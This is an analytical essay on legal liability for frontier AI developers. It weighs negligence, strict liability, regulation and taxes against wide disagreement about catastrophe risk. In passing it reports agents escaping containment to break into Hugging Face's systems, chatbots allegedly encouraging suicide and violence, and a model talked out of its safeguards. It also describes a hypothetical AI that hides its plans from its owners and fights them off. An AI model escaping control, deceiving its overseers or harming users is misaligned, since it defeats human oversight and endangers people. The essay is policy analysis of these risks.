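# Liability for Frontier AI as a Policy Robust to Disagreement About the Size of the Risk

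## Who pays when AI does harm, and why the size of the risk is disputed

Tort liability is the duty to pay for harm that one has wrongfully or dangerously caused to others, and civil courts enforce it. A cyclist who sues the driver who knocked her down is using tort law. In the United States, judges make most of this law as they decide cases, and each state has its own version. Tort law covers new activities as soon as they begin, without new legislation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that it therefore already applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Whether a developer has to pay when its model does damage depends on which rule the court applies and what the injured person can prove.

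### What a claimant has to prove

The ordinary rule is negligence, which means liability only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a Washington discussion of AI agents, lists four things the claimant must show: a duty of care, a breach of it, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. The claim fails if any of these is missing. For example, a driver who hits a pedestrian while texting owed other road users reasonable care, breached that duty by looking at a phone, and so caused the pedestrian's broken leg.

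Each gets harder when an AI model did the damage. A developer owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of bodily injury or property damage, whether or not they are customers. The duty is narrower for other losses. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a consumer, no one has to pay under existing negligence doctrine, because the duty seldom extends to purely financial loss. Litigants also dispute the duty when a person committed the violence. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she says its chatbot ChatGPT encouraged. According to Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that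 could have prevented the attack.

To decide whether a developer breached its duty of care, a court compares what it did with what a careful developer would have done. Breaking a safety statute or falling below industry custom weighs heavily against a defendant. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this comparison is too narrow to do much good. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), he says that a court hearing a car accident case will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large SUV or whether the trip was worth the risk to others on the road. By the same logic, a court would ask whether a developer ran the standard tests before release, but not whether it should have released a system that nobody fully understands. On Weil's reading, a developer that did all the usual testing would probably owe nothing if someone then talked the model out of its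 safeguards and used it to run a huge internet scam, even if the developer's engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Ramakrishnan reads the same doctrine more broadly. He expects negligence to cover a company's risky internal use of a model, poor security against theft, and carelessly giving others a dangerous model that has no defect. Either reading could be right, because courts have decided too few cases to settle the question.

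Causation can also be hard to prove. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions and that the deaths would not have happened without his exchanges with it. The mother's estate has brought a separate suit in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let the two suits run in parallel in April 2026, a procedural ruling that did not decide fault. An injury usually has to be foreseeable as well. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told the New York Times, in an article that The Indian Express reprinted, that he doubts this will be easy to establish when a model does something harmful for the first time. It should become easier as incidents are publicised, since each one makes the next more foreseeable.

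Some harms people fear from AI give nobody a claim for damages. If a model floods an election with false stories, no individual voter has suffered the kind of injury that courts award money for.

When AI does harm, the defendant is the company. A former Federal Trade Commission official told the panel that Keith covered, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." In California, a statute bars developers from defending themselves by blaming the technology itself.

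### Liability without fault

Strict liability makes people liable for harm they cause, however much care they took. Weil's examples are a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand and rubble from somebody's dynamite that hits you. The tiger's owner has to pay even if they bought the best cage on the market, and the blasting crew has to pay even if it followed every procedure. The claimant doesn't have to prove breach, one of the four things required in a negligence claim.

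The rule applies only to certain activities. An abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, stays dangerous despite reasonable care. To identify one, US courts draw on six factors in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the case law: how high the risk is, how great the harm is likely to be, whether care can eliminate the risk, whether the activity is common, whether it suits its location, and what it is worth to the community. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* applies these factors to escaped AI agents. Even when the rule applies, it covers only harm that comes from the danger itself. A visitor who trips over the sleeping tiger would have to prove that the owner was negligent.

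Training a frontier model meets some of the criteria for an abnormally dangerous activity. Few firms do it, the possible harm is large, and no known precaution removes the risk. It fits poorly with the criterion that weighs the danger against the activity's value to the community, because the benefits may be enormous. Van der Merwe and colleagues think strict liability is conceivable, but they caution that courts are reluctant to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities and usually decline to apply the rule to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its control, as a publicly released model has.

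Products liability, the law on defective goods, combines strict and fault-based standards in a mix that varies by state. It would matter a good deal to developers if it applied to them, but according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

### What the defendant pays, and who pays otherwise

A claimant who wins normally receives compensatory damages, a payment equal to the harm suffered. If a computer worm built with an AI model destroys $40 million of property, the award is $40 million. Punitive damages are an additional payment meant to punish the defendant or deter others, and US law strictly limits them. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's proposals, treats these limits and the need to prove negligence as the two main gaps in current law.

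When an AI system does harm and its developer does not pay for it, someone else does. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that produces it an externality. OpenAI develops agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and earns revenue by selling access to them. In July 2026 some of its agents got out of an environment that was supposed to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion, and its chief executive has no plans to sue, according to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, so for now Hugging Face bears that part of the cost. Weil argues that a company will take more risks if it can leave such costs with others than if it has to pay them itself. Liability is one way to make the company pay them.

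### Rules before the harm, payment after it

The main alternative to liability is ex ante regulation, meaning rules, tests or licences that apply before any harm has happened. A regulator might require every new model to pass a test for hacking ability, and refuse a licence to one that fails. A company that skipped the test would be breaking the law even if nothing went wrong. Under tort law alone, it would owe nothing for skipping the test until somebody got hurt. With licensing, an official decides in advance what is safe enough, while with liability the developer decides, knowing that a court may later disagree and make it pay.

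Van der Merwe and colleagues see merits in liability. Courts can judge each case on its facts, whereas a rulebook goes out of date, and an industry will find it harder to capture many courts across many states than a single agency. But years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and most claims settle first, which produces very little new law. If they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in a reply titled *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

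In practice, liability and regulation overlap. California and New York both require frontier developers by law to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, and a developer that ignored such a law would give a claimant useful evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan still calls the regulation of model development and release "anemic", which leaves it mostly to the courts, for now, to hold developers accountable.

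In the United States today, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to frontier developers. It is largely untested against them because the first suits are still in the courts. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still arguing in November 2026 that established law does not recognise the claims over the Florida State University shooting.

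### How far apart the estimates are

Legislatures could replace this uncertainty with detailed rules, but they would have to decide how strict the rules should be. That depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and informed people disagree enormously about that.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is the most recent large forecasting exercise. It surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction) in May and June 2026. It asked about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant by 2030. The estimate was five times higher, at 10%, if AI progresses fast enough to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and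 physical tasks by then.

Individuals are much further apart than that. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean three times the median implies that a minority gave very high numbers. The same paper reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the question before anyone had spoken. These people had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, so their answer is a poor guide to general opinion, but it shows what a concerned and reasonably informed group can believe.

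*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an older and much smaller exercise that deliberately brought the two camps together, with 22 forecasters and domain experts taking part. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptical participants' estimate of 0.12%. These figures are useful reference points for a worried advocate, who thinks the risk is large enough to need action now, and a sceptic, who thinks it is small.

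More expertise may not resolve the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety research. Reading more might make them worry more, but people who are already worried are also more likely to do the reading, so we can't tell from this finding who is right. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked researchers an open question about what worries them most. Only about 3% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk. The question measures what comes to mind first, and someone could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

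People disagree less about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. These estimates differ by a factor of two, compared with a factor of 170 for existential catastrophe.

A hypothetical example shows why the larger disagreement stalls legislation. Suppose a strict licensing rule costs $50 billion and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. If that chance is 20%, the rule prevents $1 trillion in expected losses, far more than it costs. If the chance is 0.12%, as the sceptic believes, the rule prevents only $6 billion in expected losses, for a net loss of $44 billion. In general, a rule that costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk of a loss L is worth having only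 if the probability of that loss exceeds C/(f × L). Here that threshold is 1%, which falls between the two camps' estimates, so they disagree about whether the rule is worth having.

Weakening the rule does not help much. A version that costs $5 billion and removes a twentieth of the risk has the same 1% threshold. The sceptic still pays about eight times what the rule is worth to him, and the worried advocate still sees a 19% chance of disaster.

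If the loss were $100 trillion, the strict rule would just pass even at the sceptic's probability. But the result would then depend on f, and nobody has measured how far licences or tests reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. Weil, who takes the danger seriously, believes that no set of rules short of a global ban on training beyond some level of capability could ensure safety. A legislator who chooses how strict a rule should be is therefore also choosing a probability, even if the bill doesn't include one. Making developers pay for harm is attractive because the cost is supposed to rise and fall with the harm itself, so nobody has to agree on the probability first.

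## Why a duty to pay for harm is said to suit both sceptics and worried advocates

The economist Robin Hanson worries less than many people about an imminent AI catastrophe, but he doesn't want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. In *Foom Liability*, a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asks for "robust" policies, which bring big benefits if the risk is high and impose little burden if it is low. He proposes liability for the owners of AI systems as a compromise that meets both conditions.

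"Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system working to improve itself makes a sudden, enormous gain in ability. Its goals change as it grows, its owners fail to notice or act until it can hide its plans or fight them off, and it then kills everyone. Because this scenario requires so many specific steps, Hanson thinks there should be many near misses for every full disaster. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or break away from its owners without being able to do much damage. If developers had to pay heavily for near misses, they would work to prevent them, and he expects that work to make the full disaster less likely too.

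Hanson would make the liability strict, because nobody can yet judge how much care is enough. He would also require insurance and use a formula to increase damages for incidents that came closer to the full disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent worried advocate, replied that he could see such a regime helping if it applied worldwide.

Hanson's criterion is fairly easy to meet. A policy must help a lot if the danger is real and waste little if it isn't, but it need not be the best available policy at any level of risk. Other policies, such as an inexpensive duty to report incidents, could also meet it. The case for liability therefore needs some reason to think that liability in particular would cost little if AI is safe and help a lot if it is dangerous.

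### The argument from disagreement

In 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, defended the moratorium, arguing that norms around AI are still forming and that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Gabriel Weil accepts much of this description but draws the opposite conclusion.

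Rules that apply before harm occurs must be based on some estimate of the risk. Because experts disagree so widely, Weil expects such rules to be either too weak to matter or too strict to be worth having. An approval system, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines, leaves the same dispute to an agency, which still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

Liability avoids that step, because lawmakers have to agree only that whoever causes harm should pay for it. The amount owed will be small if AI turns out to be safe and large if it turns out to be dangerous. In Weil's words, liability "scales automatically with risk". He also uses Frazier's point about expertise to support liability. If governments know little about AI risk, he argues, that is a reason to let the companies that know more choose the precautions, and to make them pay if they choose badly.

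Payments follow harm automatically, but a developer has to choose its precautions beforehand, according to what it expects to pay. Weil made the same point in 2024, when he wrote that the expectation of liability, more than the awards themselves, has to shape companies' decisions. So somebody still has to estimate the risk, and under liability that person works for the developer, which loses money if the estimate is too low.

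In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan observed that the disagreement that motivates the scheme could also undermine it, because developers and their insurers may not know what to avoid. Weil answered that regulators would be in a worse position, because they would need to know both how big the risks are and what to do about them. He conceded that liability would not help if a developer released a system that looked safe on everything anyone could know and it then killed everybody, but he thought no other policy short of a ban would help either.

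His answer holds when liability is compared with detailed rules, but it doesn't show that disagreement about the risk is harmless once a liability law is in force. A developer that misjudges the risk will still choose the wrong precautions.

### The standard model of care

The economic theory behind the argument is older than the AI debate. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sets it out in a survey of the field, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005). A developer spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction than the one before. An accident causes harm H. The total cost to society is the cost of the care plus the expected harm:

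x + p(x)H

The best level of care is the x that minimizes this sum. At that point, the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, so −p′(x)H = 1.

Suppose a developer spends x on care, p(x) is the resulting probability of an accident, and H is the harm an accident would do. If the developer pays nothing when strangers get hurt, it has no financial reason to count the expected harm, p(x)H, so it minimises x alone and spends nothing on care. If it has to pay H in full whenever it causes an accident, its expected total cost is x + p(x)H, which is the same as the total cost to society. It therefore saves itself the most money by choosing the level of care that is best for everyone.

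The probability of an accident, p(x), can be written as r × g(x), where r is the chance of an accident if the developer takes no care and g(x) is the fraction of that chance that remains after it has spent x on care. Sceptics and worried advocates disagree about r. A developer that expects to pay for harm spends a lot on care if r is large and little or nothing if r is small. The legal rule itself doesn't depend on r, because it requires only that the developer pay H. A court has to measure the harm that happened, but it doesn't need to know r.

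This works only for strict liability. In the model, a negligence rule can also produce the right amount of care if the court requires the x that minimises the total. The developer then spends exactly that much and owes nothing. But to find that x, the court has to know how p(x) behaves, so the judge and jury have to take a view on r, the number that the legislature couldn't agree on.

In the model, negligence also leads developers to take on too many risky projects. A developer that has taken the required care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it carries on with projects that aren't worth their full cost. Shavell shows that this excess matters more as the remaining expected harm grows. Negligence therefore does worst in the dangerous world, where the worried advocate needs it most. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on existing US law, which for now clearly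 offers only negligence.

### Two worlds and three policies

As an invented example, suppose that a model could cause an accident that does $10 billion of harm, and that a precaution costing $30 million a year would cut the risk by 90%. Without the precaution, the yearly probability of the accident is 1 in 100,000 in a low-risk world and 1 in 100 in a high-risk world.

In the low-risk world, the expected harm is $100,000 a year, and the precaution would prevent $90,000 of it. A liable developer rightly skips the precaution because it costs $30 million. In the high-risk world, the expected harm is $100 million a year and the precaution would prevent $90 million of it, so the same developer buys the precaution under the same law. The table gives the yearly cost to society, including the precaution and the remaining expected harm.

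| Policy | Low-risk world | High-risk world |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | $0.1 million | $100 million |
| Mandatory precaution | $30.01 million | $40 million |
| Strict liability | $0.1 million | $40 million |

A mandate wastes almost $30 million a year in the low-risk world, while having no policy forgoes a net benefit of $60 million a year in the high-risk world. Liability matches the cost of having no policy in the low-risk world and the cost of a mandate in the high-risk world.

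A legislator who can choose only between the mandate and no policy has to estimate how likely the high-risk world is. On these figures, the mandate is the better choice if that chance is above about one in three. If liability is also an option, the legislator doesn't need this estimate, because liability does at least as well as either alternative in both worlds. This is a stronger result than Hanson asked for, so liability could perform somewhat worse in practice than in the table and still be a robust policy.

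The developer applies the same threshold the legislature would have used, C/(f × L), which here is 1 in 300. Under liability, the developer does the calculation instead of the legislature, and the answer can differ from one model to the next.

The choice between a mandate and strict liability also affects which models get released. Suppose a model in the high-risk world is worth $35 million a year, both to its developer and to society. The precaution costs $30 million a year and still leaves other people with $10 million a year in expected harm. Under a mandate, the developer pays only for the precaution, so it keeps $5 million and releases the model. A strictly liable developer would have to cover the full $40 million, so it would not release the model. Weil relies on this when he argues that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only where the risks exceed the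 expected benefits.

The row for no policy assumes that the developer takes no care unless the law gives it a reason to. That understates the care taken by any company that fears for its reputation, or whose staff fear dying in a catastrophe. But a company can have far less to lose than the world does. On AXRP, Weil imagined a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world, which he thinks is a good bet for the company but a bad one for everyone else.

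The example also treats the mandate as a single fixed rule. A regulator that knew which world it was in could require the precaution only where it was worthwhile, and would do as well as liability. Shavell accepts the general point that regulation, taxes and liability can all produce the best result if the state knows the harms, the benefits, and the cost and effect of every precaution. Liability does better in the table because the developer knows which world it is in and the regulator doesn't.

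### Three claims that people run together

Supporters of liability tend to claim that it gives good results whether the risk is large or small, that it can be enacted without first agreeing on the risk, and that it makes use of what developers know. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

The claim that liability gives good results whether the risk is large or small is about consequences, and Hanson's criterion measures those consequences. The claim could be true of a law that no legislature will pass. A sceptic might accept every figure in the table and still vote against a liability bill because he distrusts juries.

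Weil's main point is that legislators can pass a liability law without first agreeing on the size of the risk. That alone is a weak reason to pass one, since legislators can also easily agree on useless measures, such as commissioning another study. The point also holds better for some kinds of liability than for others. The harm itself determines the amount of ordinary compensatory damages, but Hanson's scheme adds payments based on how close an incident came to disaster. He acknowledges that people who accepted the scheme would still have to argue over the numbers in his formula. Worried advocates will want higher numbers than sceptics, so some of the original dispute will return.

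The claim about developers' knowledge would matter even if everyone agreed on the overall risk, as Shavell (1983) shows in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. In the model, each party would cause a different amount of harm in an accident, from $10,000 to $100,000, and knows its own figure. The regulator knows exactly how the figures are distributed but can't tell which party has which, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best it can do is to require $86.12 of care, the right amount for a party that would cause the average harm of $55,000. Parties that would cause less harm than average then spend too much on care, and those that would cause more spend too little.

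Frontier AI plausibly has the same problem. Two models of similar size can differ greatly in how well their developers have tested and secured them, and the developers are best placed to know. Weil adds that a company has little reason to do more than a rulebook requires, or to keep looking for dangers once its product has been approved and is on sale. Under strict liability, any cheap way of preventing harm saves the developer money, whether or not a regulator has thought of it.

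### When liability beats regulation

Better information on the developer's side isn't enough to settle the choice. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a risk:

1. whether private parties or the public authority know more about the risky activity;
2. whether the parties could pay in full for the harm they might do;
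3. whether they might escape being sued for it;
4. how much each system costs to administer.

In the 1983 model, liability has the advantage when the parties know more than the authority. Regulation is favoured when a party can't pay for the harm or has a good chance of never being sued, because a party that expects to pay for only part of the harm will take too little care. Administrative costs tend to favour liability, since courts act only after harm has happened, while inspectors have to check everybody all the time.

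In Shavell's numerical example, liability works better than the uniform standard when each party has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and also when the figures are $70,000 and 65%. At $60,000 and 50%, the uniform standard works better, even though the regulator knows no more than in the other cases. Liability makes use of a developer's superior knowledge only if the developer expects to pay damages for ignoring it.

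He then compares the theory with how societies actually use liability and regulation. Tort law mostly handles ordinary accidents, such as a man cutting down a tree that lands on his neighbour's garage. The man knows more about the tree than any agency could, he can probably pay for the damage, and it is clear who caused it. Dam collapses, nuclear accidents and exposure to asbestos are heavily regulated, because the losses can exceed the assets of whoever caused them, and illnesses from exposure may appear decades later with no clear source. In some of these fields the regulator may also understand the danger better than the company, because judging it takes specialist medical or ecological knowledge.

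Frontier AI has features of both groups. Defective software that a model writes for a client is close to the tree and the garage, while a pandemic that a model helps someone to start is much closer to the nuclear accident, except that the developer may understand the technology better than any agency. Shavell's framework therefore supports liability most clearly for moderate, traceable harms, but sceptics and worried advocates disagree mostly about catastrophes such as the pandemic.

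Shavell usually recommends combining liability with regulation. In his example, if parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing suit, the best policy is liability plus a requirement to spend at least $70 on precautions. The regulator would require $86.12 if there were no liability. The $70 minimum affects only parties that would cause less than about $13,000 in harm, because the rest already spend more than that for fear of being sued. An advocate of liability can accept such a low minimum without giving up much, because most of the incentive still comes from the duty to pay.

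### Why a tax on AI risk would bring the disagreement back

Economists have another standard remedy for externalities, a tax equal to the expected harm. Like liability, it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. If an AI developer had to pay the government each year for the risk it created, it would reduce that risk wherever doing so cost less than paying the tax.

However, a tax works well only if the government estimates the expected harm correctly, because the rate depends on that estimate. In the two-world example, the correct tax on a developer without the precaution is $100,000 a year if the risk is low and $100 million if it is high. If a worried legislature chooses $100 million and cuts the bill to $10 million for anyone who takes the precaution, the developer will spend $30 million on the precaution to save $90 million in tax. In the low-risk world, that wastes as much as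 the mandate did. If a sceptical legislature chooses $100,000, the developer will pay the tax and skip the precaution. In the high-risk world, that forgoes the same $60 million as having no policy.

In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2011) argues that a tax can't in practice reflect everything that affects expected harm, whereas liability requires only that injurers pay for the harm that occurs. But a tax applies even when nobody sues. In his model, the best arrangement is to apply liability in full and add a tax only to make up for cases in which victims don't sue.

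Weil once campaigned for a carbon tax but wouldn't copy it for AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so the government can measure emissions and charge by the ton. Suing over climate damage is hard because everyone in the world contributed to it. With AI, he expects that a specific system will usually have done the harm, so the victim will know whom to sue. But AI risk has no standard unit to tax, and a tax on model size would charge a careful developer as much as a reckless one. He would prefer a "misalignment tax", a cost that falls on developers whose systems pursue aims the developers didn't intend, and he thinks liability would act as one. He adds that if officials could accurately measure a model's danger at release, they could simply decide whether to allow it.

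This is a good argument against a tax as the main policy, though a worried advocate might value a tax because it collects a modest sum every year, before anything has gone wrong. In the high-risk world, a developer without the precaution would pay $100 million a year, which it might well afford even if it could never pay $10 billion at once.

### What has to be true

The argument at full strength rests on four premises, and the two-world example shows what happens if each one fails.

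Sceptics have reason to accept liability only if it costs little when the risk is low. The table includes the costs of precautions and accidents but leaves out legal fees, mistaken verdicts, and money that developers spend to protect themselves from lawsuits without making anyone safer. If those came to more than about $30 million a year, liability would do worse than the mandate in the low-risk world.

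Developers have to judge the risk correctly. Suppose a developer in the high-risk world sincerely believes it is in the low-risk one. Because it expects the precaution to save only $90,000, it skips it and costs society a net $60 million a year, even though the law has given it the right incentive. Informed people's estimates are so far apart that some developers are probably wrong by a large factor.

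For liability to work, victims have to be able to trace the harm to the developer and win their case. If the developer in the high-risk world thinks there is only a 30% chance that it would have to pay after an accident, the precaution is worth $27 million to it (30% of $90 million). That is less than the $30 million the precaution costs, so the developer skips it.

Finally, the developer has to be able to pay. A developer with $3 billion in assets and no insurance can lose at most $3 billion, however much harm it does. The precaution again saves it only $27 million a year, so it again skips the precaution. The catastrophes that worried advocates mainly have in mind would cost trillions of dollars, far more than $10 billion, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue.

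## Whether liability costs developers little if the risk is small

The two-world example left out the cost of lawyers, insurers and mistaken verdicts. A developer that has to deal with all three can expect to pay roughly

(1 + m)(P + W + D)

a year. Here P is what it pays for harm that its models really cause, W is what it pays when a court wrongly blames it, D is the cost of defending claims, and m is the margin that insurers add for their own expenses and profit.

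As models get safer, P shrinks towards zero, but W and D may not, because people come to harm for many reasons unrelated to AI. If enough people use a model, some will have used it shortly before something terrible happened.

Liability could cost a developer a lot even if its product causes no harm. In the following example, every figure except the suicide rate is invented. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million American users and no effect on their risk of suicide. At the US national rate of about 14 per 100,000, some 14,000 of them would die by suicide each year. If one family in a hundred sued, and each suit cost $500,000 to defend, the developer would spend $70 million on lawyers. If courts wrongly blamed the chatbot in one suit out of twenty and awarded $10 million each time, it would pay another $70 million. If an insurer covered these costs and added a 25% margin, the developer would pay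 $175 million a year.

Spread over all 100 million users, the $175 million cost of the suits is $1.75 each, which a company charging $20 a month would hardly notice. But the suits wouldn't come evenly from all users. If they all came from two million people who talked to the chatbot about their mental health, the cost would be $87.50 for each of those people. The developer can't reduce this cost by taking more care, since the chatbot isn't hurting anyone. It can only make the chatbot refuse to discuss mental health, and some of those conversations may have been helping people.

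Not all of the $175 million is a loss to society. A wrongful award moves money from a company to a family, whereas insurers and the lawyers on both sides use up time and labour. How much of the total counts against liability as a policy also depends on the alternative. Negligence law already allows suits like these, and a licensing rule wouldn't stop them unless it also gave developers immunity. A legislature considering strict liability should therefore count only what strict liability would add to the cost of present law, though anyone who prefers immunity can fairly count the whole amount.

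### Suits that have nothing to do with catastrophe

A sceptic may also find that P is large, because liability covers every injury that meets the legal test. Someone can think AI has almost no chance of killing a tenth of humanity and still expect it to give thousands of people bad medical advice.

The injury suits so far concern ordinary harms. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google on claims including negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices. Kevin Frazier describes the case in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), written shortly after a federal judge refused to dismiss it. Ramakrishnan lists three more suits from later in 2025: Raine v. OpenAI in California in August, Montoya v. Character Technologies in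 Colorado in September, and Shamblin v. OpenAI in California in November. The suits over the Soelberg deaths and the Florida State University shooting also concern ordinary harms.

These claims would exist even if everybody agreed that AI couldn't cause a catastrophe. If the chatbots did contribute to the deaths, the payments serve the policy's purpose, which is to make developers pay for real harm. But a sceptic can't infer from a tiny chance of catastrophe that developers will owe little. That requires separate estimates of how much ordinary harm AI will do and how many people will sue over harm it didn't do.

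### Negligence and strict liability when AI is safe

The choice of legal rule affects each part of the cost differently.

| Cost | If the true risk falls | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for real harm (P) | Falls towards zero | Only for harm due to carelessness | For all harm the model causes |
| Wrongful judgments (W) | Depends mainly on how many people use the model | If the model did no harm, the court must be wrong about both care and cause | The court need only be wrong about cause |
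| Legal defence (D) | Depends on how many people sue | Each case includes a dispute about care, but judges can dismiss some early | Each case is simpler, but more people have a reason to sue |
| Insurers' margin (m) | May stay high while accident data are scarce | Applies to a smaller sum if the developer is careful | Applies to a larger sum |

Weil argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. He is responding to critics, who often assume that courts would handle strict liability badly. He is right about cases in which the cause is obvious. If an agent empties a stranger's bank account and the logs record every step, a strict liability trial is mostly about the amount of damages. A negligence trial might need months of expert evidence on whether the developer had tested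 the agent properly.

His reply helps much less when the dispute is about cause, as it is likely to be in many chatbot suits. In the suicide example, suppose that a court has a one in four chance of wrongly finding a careful developer careless, whatever it decides about cause. Under negligence, a family whose relative the chatbot didn't harm would then win only if the court was wrong about both cause and care, rather than about cause alone. That would cut wrongful awards from seven a year to fewer than two, and their cost from $70 million to $17.5 million. For the same number of suits, strict liability would be cheaper only if arguing about care added more than $375,000 to the cost of defending each one. Strict liability would probably also attract more suits, since they would be easier to win.

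Negligence also gives judges ways to end a case before it reaches a jury. They can rule that the defendant owed no duty, as US courts have done for car dealers who don't check whether their customers have valid driving licences. Ramakrishnan concedes that mistakes, legal costs and pressure to settle would still make developers too cautious under negligence, so he suggests that judges may need to dismiss many AI claims early.

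Negligence may well be the cheaper rule for developers if AI is safe, but in Shavell's model it performs worst when the remaining danger is large. The sceptic and the worried advocate may therefore both want liability but prefer different rules, which is a problem for the argument from disagreement.

### Ball's objection from the history of innovation

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks American tort law has already shown how expensive liability can become. His main example in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025) is the weedkiller Roundup. In 2014 a hose broke and soaked Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper in California, with weedkiller. Some months later he learned that he had non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A jury awarded him $289 million, which fell to $21 million on appeal. Roughly 154,000 more suits followed, and they have cost the manufacturer over $10 billion.

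The jury was less clearly wrong than Ball suggests when he presents it as finding danger where the experts had found none. He lists the World Health Organization among the bodies that consider the chemical an unlikely carcinogen, but the WHO's cancer research agency classified it in 2015 as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Still, the company had to pay even though the US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed with the juries. A developer could likewise have to pay even if its model had passed every official test.

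He adds that most people with genuine injuries get nothing from the courts while a few win enormous sums, and he calls the result a casino. The case for liability depends on companies paying more when they do more harm. If payments depend largely on luck, they tell a developer little about which precautions are worth taking.

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball (2025) observes that new technologies have often done well where the law limited liability, and gives Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media as examples. His most important case is software, which has driven much of American growth for two decades. Software makers disclaim responsibility in terms of service that customers can't negotiate.

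The pattern is suggestive, but liability may not explain it. Governments are more likely to protect a technology they already expect to be valuable, and software would probably have grown quickly anyway because copying it costs almost nothing. The list also leaves out inventive industries that are often sued. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) reports that medical and pharmaceutical cases made up 55% of the federal product liability cases pending between 2015 and 2020. Medical device companies still do a great deal of research. Ball himself doubts that software's protection will last for AI, and would settle for a safe harbour for developers that follow agreed best practices.

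A reader broadly sympathetic to Hanson's proposal raised a similar objection about small aircraft. The reader worried about what liability had done to the industry, since most of the planes people fly are decades old or homemade. Aircraft makers also need a regulator's approval for their designs, so the age of the planes doesn't show how much of the damage lawsuits caused. Congress provided a partial test in 1994, when it ended most of the manufacturers' liability for small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making small piston-engined planes in the 1980s, started again. That supports the objection, but the economy was also growing strongly, and with only one industry there is nothing to compare the recovery with.

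### Frazier's objection to state courts

Frazier, writing in AI Frontiers, worries less about the level of liability than about who would set it. When he wrote, US legislatures, mostly state ones, were considering more than 1,000 AI bills. AI companies sell the same product nationwide, so they would need lawyers to track every state's version of vague terms such as "unreasonable risk". A large developer already has a compliance department, but a start-up may not be able to afford one. Daniel Lyons (2025) similarly argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that special penalties for AI would favour organizations with more money and discourage people from using AI. He argues that general legal principles should apply instead.

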